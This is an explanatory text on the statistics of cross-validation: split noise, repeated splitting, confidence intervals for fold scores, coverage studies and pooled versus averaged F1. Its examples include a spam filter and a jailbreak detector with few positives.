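Split noise can be larger for models whose predictions depend on very few training examples. Nearest-neighbour prediction, for example, copies the outcome of the single most similar training example, so moving that example to another fold changes the prediction. In a simulation with 25 examples and squared error, O'Connell and Speiser repeated five-fold cross-validation six times and found that the remaining split noise was 2.8% of the sampling variance. By their formula, a single run would have six times as much, about 17%.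 For a model that always predicts the average outcome, the corresponding figure is under 4%.

### The experiments behind "split repeatedly"

Despite these small figures, Eve and colleagues recommend that researchers "split repeatedly", often well beyond five splits. They support this with experiments on synthetic and real data.

They started from datasets much larger than researchers usually have and took small study sets from them. They split each study set at random many times, always testing on 20% of it, and trained a new model on each split. They also scored every model on a separate set of between 100,000 and 600,000 examples, which gave its true performance almost exactly. The difference between a model's test score and its true performance is noise caused by the small test set, and they measured how much averaging over K splits reduced that noise. They express the reduction as a sample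 gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give the same precision.

The synthetic task was to predict a number that depends linearly on five features. The real tasks were recognising tumour tissue in microscope images (PatchCamelyon) and predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews. The Yelp task used the language models BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Qwen3-0.6B, all fully fine-tuned.

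| Task and training size | Learning procedure | Gain at 5 splits | At 20 splits | At 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000 | ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 | 200 randomised decision trees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 | small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Synthetic, 1,000 | ridge on 50 random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| PatchCamelyon, 400 | three image networks | 4.6–5.3 | 7.6–11.1 | |
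| Yelp, 1,000 | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | |
| Yelp, 1,000 | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | |
| Yelp, 1,000 | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | |

The synthetic figures come from 1,000 study sets and are fairly precise. The real-task figures come from 50 study sets and are less precise, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7 for XLM-RoBERTa at 20 splits. Eve and colleagues estimate that with 50 study sets their method overstates gains by 3% to 14%. But gains kept growing after the fifth split in every experiment on the real tasks, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single chance result.

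Ridge regression and the decision trees level off just below 5. Testing on all of the data instead of 20% makes the test set five times larger, and for a stable learner that is the most that splitting can achieve. The neural networks and the random-features model go well above 5 because they get different examples wrong each time they learn from a slightly different training set or start from new random numbers.

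The spam example shows how this raises the gain above 5. Suppose a stable filter always gets the same 12% of messages wrong. Each message then scores 0 or 1 however often the filter is retrained, so the estimate depends heavily on how many hard messages are among the 500. Now suppose a filter is so unstable that a newly trained model has an 88% chance of labelling any given message correctly. After many rounds of training, every message's average score is about 0.88, and the choice of 500 messages hardly matters. Real classifiers lie between these extremes, and repeated splitting helps more the closer they are to the second.

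Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split, a common practice in deep learning, produces a much smaller gain than training on new splits. In another synthetic experiment, with 100 training examples, Eve and colleagues trained each model 20 times, either on one split with new seeds or on 20 different splits. The gain for the small neural network was 2.1 with the fixed split and 6.7 with new splits, and for the random-features model it was 2.3 and 9.3. Ridge regression has no random seed, so all 20 runs on one split gave the same result and the gain was 1.0, compared with 3.9 for new splits.

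Tuning can add to the instability. On the synthetic task with 1,000 training examples, choosing the neural network's settings by grid search in every split raised its gain at 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2. The search selected different settings in different splits, which made the models more varied. For the decision trees, it selected nearly the same settings each time, and their gain hardly changed.

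### Predicting the gain from a few splits

Nobody with 500 labelled texts can measure the sample gain, because it requires a huge extra test set. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic that needs only the first three to five random splits, which they call the redundancy:

1. Take two of the splits and find the examples that both held out.
2. Calculate how strongly the errors of the two models on these examples are correlated. The correlation is 1 if both models always get the same examples wrong and 0 if their errors are unrelated.
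3. Average this correlation over all pairs of splits.
4. Multiply by the share of the data held out in each split.

If the redundancy is ω, the gain from K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω). With a fifth of the data held out and perfectly correlated errors, ω is 0.2, so 20 splits give a gain of 4.2, and no number of splits can give more than 5. If the correlation is 0.4, ω is 0.08, and 20 splits give a gain of about 8.

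The formula omits a term for each example's influence on the models that test the other examples, and Eve and colleagues recommend using the redundancy only to decide when to stop. The redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain at 20 splits across 663 synthetic settings, and −0.90 across 36 settings on PatchCamelyon. The evidence for text is thin, with only four Yelp settings. Their redundancies ranged from 0.078 to 0.126 and their gains from 4.9 to 11.1, and every increase in redundancy came with a lower gain.

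High redundancy is a good reason to stop adding splits, but low redundancy is a weaker guide and means only that more splits might be worthwhile. In 12,150 synthetic runs whose design the researchers had fixed in advance, no run in the top third for redundancy after three splits had a gain of 8 or more at 20 splits. In the bottom third, only about a third of the runs reached a gain of 7.

A single five-fold run cannot produce this statistic because it holds out each text only once. Two runs with different shuffles are enough for a rough check. If the classifier mislabels the same texts in both runs, more shuffles will add little.

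### Whether to repeat a five-fold run

The advice of Eve and colleagues and the theory of O'Connell and Speiser conflict less than they appear to. The sample gain compares repeated splitting with a single split that tests on 20% of the data. A researcher who has run five-fold cross-validation has already tested on every example and has most of the gain available with a stable learner. In the synthetic experiment, ridge regression needed 200 random splits to reach a gain of 4.8, about what five well-chosen folds should provide.

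The two papers also measure noise around different targets. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own true performance from its test score, which removes training instability from the calculation. Their gain describes how precisely the average score reflects the models actually trained. O'Connell and Speiser measure variation around the learning procedure's average, A(400) in the spam example. Their variance includes the risk that the 500 messages supplying all the training data were unrepresentative, which reshuffling can't remove. A gain of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the variance of the estimate of A(400) is ten times smaller.

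Random seeds account for another part of the difference. O'Connell and Speiser's theory holds a model's internal randomness fixed or averages over it, while the neural networks in Eve and colleagues' experiments drew new random numbers for every split. Repeated runs average out both the seed effects and the split noise.

The most direct evidence on repeating a five-fold run comes from PatchCamelyon, where Eve and colleagues also used repeated five-fold cross-validation, with 240 training images:

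| Network | Gain from one five-fold run | Gain from four runs |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| WideResNet101 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The intervals are wide and overlap for all three networks. Going by the point estimates, four times as much computing reduced the SD of the noise by about a quarter for two of the networks and hardly at all for the third.

Repeating cross-validation with a few extra shuffles takes little compute for a logistic regression on word counts. It keeps the published mean from depending on one arbitrary shuffle but adds little precision. Repetition is more useful for a fine-tuned language model, whose errors may change from one run to the next, but it also takes more compute. The sampling variance remains with either model because every repetition uses the same 500 messages.

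## Why five scores do not give a reliable error bar

The fold SD measures how much scores vary between single folds of 100 messages. An error bar for the fold mean should be narrower, because the mean uses all 500 messages. The textbook method divides the SD by the square root of the number of scores to get the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the spam classifier, the standard error is 3.54 / √5 = 1.58 points. Multiplying it by 1.96, the usual factor for a normal distribution, gives a 95% interval of 88.0 ± 3.1. But dividing by √5 is valid only if the five scores are independent, and fold scores usually aren't.

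### How the folds depend on one another

When scores are independent, high and low ones partly cancel, so the mean of five varies less than a single score. Scores that rise and fall together cancel less. If all five always rose and fell by the same amount, their mean would be no more informative than one score, and its standard error would equal the SD of a single score.

Any two of the five models share three quarters of their training texts. The models for folds 1 and 2, for example, are both trained on the 300 messages in folds 3, 4 and 5. If those messages are misleading, both models do worse. Each message also tests one model and helps to train the other four, so a mislabelled message in fold 1 counts as a mistake for the first model and misleads the others.

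With two folds, the training sets no longer overlap, but the two scores are still dependent because each half of the data is used to train one model and test the other.

### Three terms in the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out exactly how the dependence enters. Give each message an error of 1 if the model that never saw it in training gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The cross-validation estimate is the average of these n errors, and its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of errors, divided by n². Bengio and Grandvalet assume that the texts are independent draws from one source and that the learning algorithm ignores the order of its training texts. No pair of texts is then special, and only three different values can occur:

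- σ², the variance of one error. If the accuracy is a, this is a(1 − a).
- ω, the covariance between errors on two texts in the same fold. One model labels both, so if that model is poor, both errors become more likely.
- γ, the covariance between errors on texts in different folds, which comes from the shared training texts and from the double use of each text.

With m texts in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

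σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

For 500 messages in folds of 100, the variance of the mean cross-validation score is 0.002σ² + 0.198ω + 0.8γ, where σ² is the variance of the loss on one message, ω is the covariance between losses in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between losses in different folds. The covariances have large weights because there are many pairs of messages. If γ is 0.25% of σ², the two contribute equally to the variance.

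The spam classifier shows how this can affect an error bar. The within-fold covariance ω equals the variance of the fold models' true accuracies, so a training instability of 2 points gives ω = 0.0004. Suppose, purely for illustration, that γ is 0.0003.

| | Stable classifier (ω = γ = 0) | Unstable classifier (ω = 0.0004, γ = 0.0003) |
|---|---|---|
| True standard error of the fold mean | 1.45 points | 2.30 points |
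| Typical fold SD | 3.25 points | 3.39 points |
| Typical fold SD divided by √5 | 1.45 points | 1.52 points |

The true standard error rises by more than half, while the fold SD rises by 4%. Anything that moves all five scores together makes the mean less certain without making the scores differ more. By the formula, the square of the naive standard error, SD²/5, is on average smaller than the true variance of the mean by exactly γ, whatever the values of σ² and ω.

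### Why no formula can fix it in general

An author might hope that some cleverer combination of the 500 errors would recover γ. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on the errors is unbiased for every possible source of data. The argument is short:

1. The target contains only variances and covariances, so an unbiased formula can use only products of pairs of errors, including each error multiplied by itself.
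2. Let μ be the true average error. The average of the squared errors estimates σ² + μ². The average product of two errors from the same fold estimates ω + μ², and from different folds γ + μ².
3. Give these three averages the weights a, b and c. To reproduce the variance, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1.
4. The variance formula contains no μ², so the μ² terms must disappear, and for that the weights must add up to 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

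γ is difficult to separate from μ². The natural way to estimate μ² is to square the cross-validation estimate, but on average that square exceeds μ² by the estimate's variance, which is what the author wants to know. One dataset yields only one cross-validation estimate, so it doesn't show how much the estimate would vary across datasets. Reshuffling the folds doesn't help, because the texts stay the same. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem.

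Bengio and Grandvalet also measured how much the covariances matter, using ten folds and a least-squares regression on 30 features. With small samples, γ contributed heavily to the variance of the cross-validation estimate. With large samples, σ² dominated because the fitted models hardly differed. When they added outliers to the data, γ's contribution stayed about as large as that of σ², even with 20 training examples per feature. Ignoring the covariances could then make the variance estimate wrong by about as much as the variance.

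The theorem covers only formulas that must work for all data, so an accurate formula is still possible under assumptions about the data or the algorithm. A large language model with a fixed prompt is the easiest case, because ω and γ are then zero. The theorem also allows a biased formula whose bias is small in practice, though no formula can have a guaranteed small bias for all data, because γ can lie anywhere between −σ²/4 and σ² with five folds. Finally, the theorem applies only to the errors from cross-validation itself, so it does not cover the information an author gains by training extra models on smaller subsets.

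### Assuming a correlation

The best-known correction comes from the 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio. Let ρ be the correlation between two fold scores. The variance of the fold mean is then, on average,

SD² × (1/5 + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The estimated variance of the mean score is SD² × (1/5 + ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between scores from different folds. With ρ = 0, this is the naive SD²/5. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data held out, which is one fifth here, so the factor becomes 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45. The standard error grows by half, from 1.58 to 2.37 points.

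*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and other methods and describes the correction as heuristic. Its intervals are for the accuracy of the learning procedure, and nobody has proved that they reach their stated coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Nadeau and Bengio devised the correction for repeated random splits, whose test portions overlap by chance. The test folds in five-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so if retraining never changes the classifier, the correct ρ is 0 and the corrected interval is too wide. In the unstable example above, ρ is 0.21 and the correction is almost exactly right. An author cannot tell from five scores which case applies.

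A cruder option is to multiply the fold SD by 1.96 without dividing it first. By the same formula, the resulting interval is too wide on average whenever ρ is below 0.44. It has no other theoretical basis and no precise target. The "88.0 ± 3.5" in a typical results table is about half as wide because it shows one SD.

### Changing the target

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by estimating a narrower quantity, the average true error of the five models actually trained. If a poor draw of training texts made all five models worse, their higher error is part of that quantity, so it does not count as a mistake in the estimate.

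The margin of error is then 1.96 times the standard deviation of the individual held-out errors, divided by √n. For accuracy, the list of errors isn't needed, because the variance is R(1 − R), where R is the overall error rate. For the spam classifier, this gives ±2.8 points, the same margin as treating the 500 predictions as independent.

Bayle and colleagues proved that the coverage of these intervals approaches the nominal level as the dataset grows, provided that the learning procedure is stable. Stability here means that replacing one training text barely changes the error on a new text, apart from any change in the model's overall error rate. Popular methods such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction can meet this condition. They also tested deliberately unstable settings, with weakly regularised neural networks and deep random forests. The intervals for a single algorithm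 still worked well, because the instability was small compared with the variation in individual errors.

Bates and colleagues call the same interval the naive cross-validation interval and use it as their example of a method that fails. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Bates and colleagues want to cover the accuracy of the final model or of the learning procedure, and the interval leaves out part of the uncertainty about both. An author who discards the five fold models after cross-validation has little direct interest in their average accuracy.

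### Measuring the error with extra training runs

Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the missing uncertainty by retraining. With five folds it works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and run four-fold cross-validation on the other 400 messages.
2. Train a model on all 400 and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the gap between the two results. The gap contains the error of the four-fold estimate and also the noise of a test on 100 messages, so subtract an estimate of that noise.
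4. Do the same for every fold, reshuffle many times, and average.

On average the result equals the expected squared error of four-fold cross-validation on 400 messages. Bates and colleagues multiply it by 4/5 to adapt it to 500. They also keep the standard error between the value for 500 independent errors and √5 times that value, and they correct the estimate for the smaller training sets.

The nested cross-validation intervals are for the accuracy of the final model. The same authors showed that cross-validation estimates the average model's accuracy more precisely, but they say they chose the final model because they could estimate the error for it and not for the average. The intervals are wider as a result. The method requires 25 training runs per shuffle, which is trivial for logistic regression on word counts but takes a lot of computation for a fine-tuned language model. Many authors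 instead use "nested cross-validation" to mean tuning settings inside each training set.

### Five intervals for one classifier

All of the following are intervals for the same 500 predictions.

| Interval | Calculation | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive normal | 1.96 × 3.54/√5 | 3.1 | 84.9–91.1% |
| Naive t | 2.78 × 3.54/√5 | 4.4 | 83.6–92.4% |
| Corrected t (Nadeau–Bengio) | 2.78 × 3.54 × √0.45 | 6.6 | 81.4–94.6% |
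| Undivided fold SD | 1.96 × 3.54 | 6.9 | 81.1–94.9% |
| All 500 errors (Bayle and colleagues) | 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/500) | 2.8 | 85.2–90.8% |

The naive normal and naive t intervals differ only in the multiplier. The t interval uses 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty of an SD estimated from five scores. Even if the folds were independent, the naive normal interval would cover the true value only about 88% of the time. The corrected t interval is 50% wider than the naive t interval because it assumes the fold scores are correlated.

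The last interval is the narrowest and the most consistent from one dataset to the next. It uses 500 errors, while the others use five scores. Chance alone can put a stable classifier's fold SD anywhere from 1.1 to 5.4 points, so the half-width of the corrected t interval could range from 2.1 to 10.1 points, while that of the interval from individual errors would stay near 2.8. An interval from fold scores can also be too narrow. Ali and colleagues' fold scores for Sindhi expressions have an SD of 0.31 points, which gives a naive t interval of ±0.4, but sampling noise on 4,451 texts alone would give about ±0.9.

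Nested cross-validation needs the classifier to be retrained, so its interval can't be calculated from the five scores. The method's limits would keep the interval's half-width between about 2.8 and 6.4 points.

### How often the intervals are right

Researchers check coverage by drawing many datasets from a source whose true answer they know, building an interval from each, and counting how many contain the truth. Bates and colleagues did this with ten folds and nominal 90% intervals, which should miss 10% of the time. They compared the interval from individual errors with nested cross-validation using 200 shuffles. These are their results for logistic regression, with the final model's error as the target:

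| Examples | Features | Lowest possible error | Missed by the ordinary interval | Missed by the nested interval | Nested width relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 20 | 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 22% | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 22% | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 | 1,000, correlated | 13% | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

In the rows with 1,000 features, only four of them mattered, and the model had to find them. In a separate demonstration of the 90-example case, the ordinary intervals missed the true value 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be 1.6 times wider. The problem shrinks with more data. For least squares with 20 features, the ordinary interval contained the true value too rarely until there were about 400 examples.

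Bayle and colleagues drew 500 training sets at each size they tested, from 700 to 11,000 examples, using a particle-physics dataset and a collection of flight delays. Nearly all the interval methods came close to 95% coverage, including the t interval from fold scores, and their own method gave the narrowest intervals. The exception was the uncorrected t interval from repeated random splits, whose coverage was far too low. The researchers had chosen stable settings for these tests, and each method had to cover only the average error of the models it had trained.

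The broadest comparison is by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who tested 13 methods on 19 tabular problems with up to seven learning algorithms. They drew 500 datasets for each combination, at sizes from 100 to 10,000, and calculated the true error on 100,000 further examples. Eighteen of the 19 sources were simulated, because hardly any real dataset is large enough for this design. The main results exclude three sources on which every method did badly, mainly because of extreme outliers.

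The interval from individual errors was consistently narrow and contained the true value slightly too rarely. It performed worst with decision trees, and using more folds made it worse still. For decision trees and random forests, its coverage of the full model's error fell as the datasets grew. These algorithms kept improving with more data, so the fold models were measurably worse than the full model, and as the interval narrowed, it missed the full model's error more often. Its coverage of the fold models' average error, which is what it estimates, stayed stable.

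For datasets of up to 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 shuffles, which takes 625 training runs. Their alternative is Conservative-Z, another method from Nadeau and Bengio. It divides the data into two halves that share no texts, estimates the error separately in each and uses the difference between the two estimates to gauge the uncertainty. Each estimate uses only half the data, so the interval is somewhat too wide. For larger datasets they recommend the corrected t interval with at least 25 random splits, each testing on 10% of the data.

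This is good evidence for the Nadeau–Bengio correction in the setting it was designed for. The study did not test the correction on five scores from five folds, so it provides little evidence about that use. Versions that held out 20% or 30% of the data also did worse than the one that held out 10%. Each method's coverage was about the same whether the target was the final model or the average model.

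### The 55% result

Roth (2026) found a much lower figure in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, using five-fold cross-validation on up to 1,850 tabular datasets with two classes. Roth set half of each dataset aside, cross-validated on the other half, and checked whether the interval for ROC-AUC contained the score on the held-out half. The nominal 95% interval, with a half-width of 1.96 times the fold SD divided by √5, contained that score only 55% of the time. Using the t multiplier instead of 1.96 raised this to 70%. The results were nearly the same for logistic regression, random forests and decision trees.

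In a second experiment on 1,761 datasets, with three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, Roth compared several intervals:

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Naive normal | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Naive t | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau–Bengio correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap, rerunning cross-validation on 500 resampled datasets | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Undivided fold SD | 87.4% | 86.5% |

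Roth recommends the undivided SD and calls it Conservative-Z, a name Nadeau and Bengio use for a different method.

The score on the half set aside, however, is only an estimate of the true value, and it is about as noisy as the cross-validation score because it comes from as many examples. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true value would contain an equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. With five independent folds, the naive normal interval would contain it about 76% of the time. The 55% should therefore be compared with 76%, and the undivided SD's 87% with about 96%. Both still fall short, which dependence between folds can help to explain, but the 55% falls short by only about half as much as a comparison with 95% suggests.

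Noise in the estimate of the true score may also explain another of Roth's findings. Coverage was 56% or 57% at every size, from under 200 rows to over 5,000, and Roth concludes that the fault is structural. But the half of the data set aside to estimate the true score grows with the dataset, so the noise in that estimate shrinks as fast as the interval does. That alone would make coverage look flat. Bates and colleagues and Bayle and colleagues, who used far larger samples to estimate the true score, found coverage close to nominal once there were several hundred examples and the learning procedure was stable.

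The result for the Nadeau–Bengio correction is also doubtful. Roth reports identical coverage for two versions with the same variance estimate and different multipliers, and explains that the multipliers happen to cancel. They can't, because a larger multiplier always gives a wider interval. On five scores, the t interval is only 5% narrower than the one based on the undivided SD, so its coverage should be a little below 87%. The reported 76% looks more like the result of the 1.96 multiplier, which would give ±4.6 instead of ±6.6 for the spam classifier.

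### What might change for text

All of these experiments used numerical or tabular data, and Roth leaves the extension to text open. The direction probably depends on the classifier.

A logistic regression on word counts often has several thousand features and a few hundred examples, much like the 1,000-feature settings in which Bates and colleagues' ordinary intervals missed two to three times as often as they should. Shrinking the coefficients more strongly makes a classifier more stable and should reduce the problem.

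With fine-tuned language models, scores also vary with the random seed, and a training run occasionally fails. None of the methods models this randomness explicitly. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that even their best methods tended to do worse when the learning procedure had random elements, and nested cross-validation with only three shuffles did notably badly with a tuned neural network. However, a pretrained model acquires most of its language ability before it is trained on the 400 messages, which could make its errors depend less on which messages are in the dataset. No experiment described here shows which effect is larger.

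For a prompted model with no training, the interval computed from individual errors is correct for accuracy if the texts are independent, and using the fold scores instead only adds noise. Every method above assumes this independence, which fails when the dataset contains copies of one template or several messages from one conversation.

Nested cross-validation and the intervals of Bayle and colleagues both require a score that is an average over texts, such as accuracy, so they do not apply to macro-F1. The methods based on fold scores can be used with any metric, though Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues did not test them on F1 or ROC-AUC.

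### When a simpler estimate does as well

Cross-validation does not necessarily give a better interval than methods that need less computation. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, compared it with the naive plug-in estimate, which is a single model's error on the full dataset it was trained on. They proved that, for large samples and a broad class of models, K-fold cross-validation never has a smaller bias or better coverage than the plug-in estimate.

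The plug-in estimate is too optimistic, while cross-validation is too pessimistic because it trains on less data. If a model's predictions approach their limit quickly as the data grow, both biases become negligible and both intervals are valid. If they approach it at a rate of n^(−1/4) or slower, the bias of K-fold cross-validation doesn't shrink fast enough relative to the width of its interval, and coverage falls below the nominal level. The plug-in interval can still be valid in this case if the random part of the model's error shrinks fast enough. In a simulation with a random forest predicting a number, five-fold intervals had clearly lower coverage than plug-in intervals, especially with large samples. Leave-one-out intervals remained valid because each model was trained on all but one example.

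The theorem requires a smooth measure of error, such as squared error, and a learning procedure whose predictions hardly change when one example is removed. Accuracy is not smooth, since a tiny change in a probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A classifier that uses more words than it has training messages can often label every training message correctly, so the plug-in estimate for the spam filter might be 100%. For small text datasets, cross-validation is therefore clearly better than scoring on the training data. Even so, the theorem shows that an interval from five folds can have the wrong centre as well as the wrong width.

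A separate test set is the other simple alternative. In the running example, an accuracy of 89% on 200 test messages gives a binomial interval of about ±4.3 points. This is wider than the ±2.8 from the 500 held-out errors, but it applies to the final model no matter how much retraining changes the classifier. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found the same trade-off when they split each dataset once and tested on 10% of it. The intervals were considerably wider than those from cross-validation, and their coverage was about four points below the nominal 95%.

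## Rare classes and scores that depend on the class balance

Many real datasets are far less balanced than the spam example, where half the messages are spam. Jailbreaks may make up only a few texts in a hundred, and a paper about a jailbreak detector usually reports recall, precision or F1 for that rare class. With 500 held-out predictions, the margin of error on accuracy is about three points or less, but the margin on the rare-class scores is several times larger because it depends on the number of rare texts in the dataset.

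### Twenty-five positives among 500 texts

Suppose that 25 of 500 messages are jailbreak attempts, the positives, and the other 475 are ordinary. With five positives in every fold, recall in a fold can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Even a classifier that never changes, and finds 68% of attempts in the long run, would have fold recalls with a standard deviation of 21 points. The five rounds might go like this:

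| Fold | Attempts found | False alarms | Attempts missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All | 17 | 3 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The classifier labels 489 of the 500 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 95%. Recall is 17 out of 25, or 68%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 48% to 83%. This interval contains every true recall for which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard errors of its expected value. It suits small counts better than the textbook formula, which gives a margin of zero when a classifier finds all 25. The Wilson interval for 25 out of 25 starts at 87%, so even a perfect score is compatible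 with a true miss rate of about one attempt in eight.

The 475 ordinary messages don't enter this calculation. With 25 attempts among 50,000 messages, the interval for recall would be the same. Only more positives narrow it:

| Positives | Found | 95% Wilson interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 | 48–83% |
| 50 | 34 | 54–79% |
| 100 | 68 | 58–76% |
| 250 | 170 | 62–73% |

These intervals assume that the texts are independent and that one classifier labelled them all. Differences between the five cross-validation models add some uncertainty, as do positives from the same person. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Similarly, 25 jailbreak attempts by four users are closer to four observations than to 25 if the claim is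 about new users.

Even with so few positives, a fold score of zero may have a cause other than bad luck. If every fold's model had a recall of 68%, the chance that a given fold would miss all five attempts is 0.3%, and the chance that at least one of the five folds would do so is under 2%. An author who sees a result like the third fold's above should look at that model and the five messages it missed. Training may have failed, or the five may be a kind of attempt that the other folds lack.

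The same scarcity affects any score that includes the rare class. If the classifier had found one more attempt, its accuracy would have risen by 0.2 points, its macro-F1 by about 1.4 and its F1 on attempts by 2.7. In Lucca's inbox, where 8 of 722 emails were offers, most folds would hold one or two offers, and finding or missing one could change that fold's recall on offers by 50 or 100 points.

### Averaged and pooled F1

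There is more than one way to get a single F1 from the five folds. The last row of the table gives the pooled score, 34/45 or 0.76, which is calculated from the totals of 17 found, 3 false alarms and 8 missed. Averaging the F1 scores of the five folds gives 0.68. A third option is to average precision and recall over the folds and combine the two averages, but precision is undefined for the third fold because its model flagged nothing.

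| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five fold scores | 0.68 |
| Mean of the fold scores, leaving out fold 3 | 0.85 |
| Averaged precision and recall, with the undefined precision set to 0 | 0.69 |
| Averaged precision and recall, leaving out only the undefined precision | 0.77 |
| Averaged precision and recall, leaving out fold 3 entirely | 0.86 |
| Pooled counts | 0.76 |

All six numbers describe the same 500 predictions, and a paper that reports only "five-fold F1" could mean any of them. The software often determines which one is reported. *aggmetrics* (Prati, 2026) describes a Python package that can leave out scores with a zero denominator or count them as zero, as one or as missing. Counting them as zero reproduces a scikit-learn setting.

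Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, worked out which method to use for combining results across folds. They had informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that researchers used different methods and mostly didn't say which. In one example, a real classifier for news articles was tested with four folds on 1,504 texts, 15 of them positive. It scored 58% with pooled counts, 69% with averaged fold scores, and 73% with averaged precision and recall. No fold had an undefined score. For another class with 16 positives, the model in one fold labelled no texts positive, and the methods gave scores from 67% to 91%.

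To find out which answer was right, they simulated classifiers whose true F1 they had set in advance. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 texts in ten folds, with between 1% and 25% positives, and they ran the simulation a million times. The pooled F1 was almost exactly right on average. The average of the fold scores was too low, but leaving out the folds with undefined precision made it too high, because the classifier did badly on those folds. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall still gave a score more than 1% too high with 5% positives. The pooled F1 also varied least across simulations when at least 5% of the texts were positive.

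The F1 score averaged over folds comes out low because each additional positive found raises F1 by less than the one before. With five positives in a fold and no false alarms, finding 1, 3 or 5 of them gives an F1 of 0.33, 0.75 or 1.00. If the classifier finds three in each of two such folds, the mean is 0.75. If it finds one in the first fold and all five in the second, the total is still six out of ten, but the mean drops to 0.67. Chance variation between small folds therefore lowers the average even when the classifier is perfectly stable.

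For a stable classifier with the rates in the example, this bias is small. If all five models had a recall of 68% and made 0.6 false alarms per fold, the expected mean of the fold scores would be about 0.74, against a true value of 0.76. Most of the eight-point gap in the example comes from the one fold that scored zero. Forman and Scholz mention that this penalty for flagging nothing makes comparisons based on averaged fold scores favour classifiers that raise more false alarms.

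The two methods also estimate different things. The pooled F1 estimates the F1 of a classifier that keeps all five fold models and picks one at random for each new text. The mean of the fold scores estimates the average F1 of one fold model on a test set of 100 texts with five positives. This average changes with the number of folds and has no practical use.

For ROC-AUC, Forman and Scholz give the opposite advice, which is to compute the area separately for each fold and average the results. Each fold's model has its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.4 from another. In their example, a classifier for a class with 38 positives had areas of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87% in four folds, an average of 92%. When they sorted the scores from all four models into a single list, the area fell to 80%, although each model's own ranking had not changed.

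Some current papers report following this advice. *Hybrid quantum learning for imbalanced blood-cell classification* (2026) calculates macro-F1 from the pooled predictions for all 821 images. *Knowledge-Guided Local-to-Global Anomaly Learning for Longitudinal Medication Trajectories* (2026) calculates ROC-AUC within each fold because score scales may differ between folds. *MarkerScout* (2026), whose patient groups have class ratios of up to 107 to 1, averages its fold scores but also prints the total counts of correct and incorrect predictions, so a reader can calculate the pooled F1.

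### What stratified folds fix

If an author assigns the 500 messages to folds at random, the number of positives per fold averages five, with a standard deviation of about two. There is a 1.6% chance that some fold will have no positives, which leaves recall and ROC-AUC undefined for that fold. With ten positives in the dataset, the chance is 47%. Stratified folds prevent this by spreading the positives evenly across the folds.

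Balanced folds are not always possible. Forman and Scholz note that if a text can carry several labels at once, it may be impossible to balance every label across the folds. Grouped folds cause a similar problem, because keeping each conversation whole can prevent an even spread of positives. If one user wrote 15 of the 25 attempts and that user's texts must stay together, one fold will hold at least 15.

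Stratification also makes less difference than its routine use suggests. When Eve and colleagues repeated their experiments on tumour images with stratified splits, the variance of the scores hardly changed for the three networks that had learned the task. The ratio of unstratified to stratified variance was between 0.75 and 1.06 for a single split, and every confidence interval included 1.

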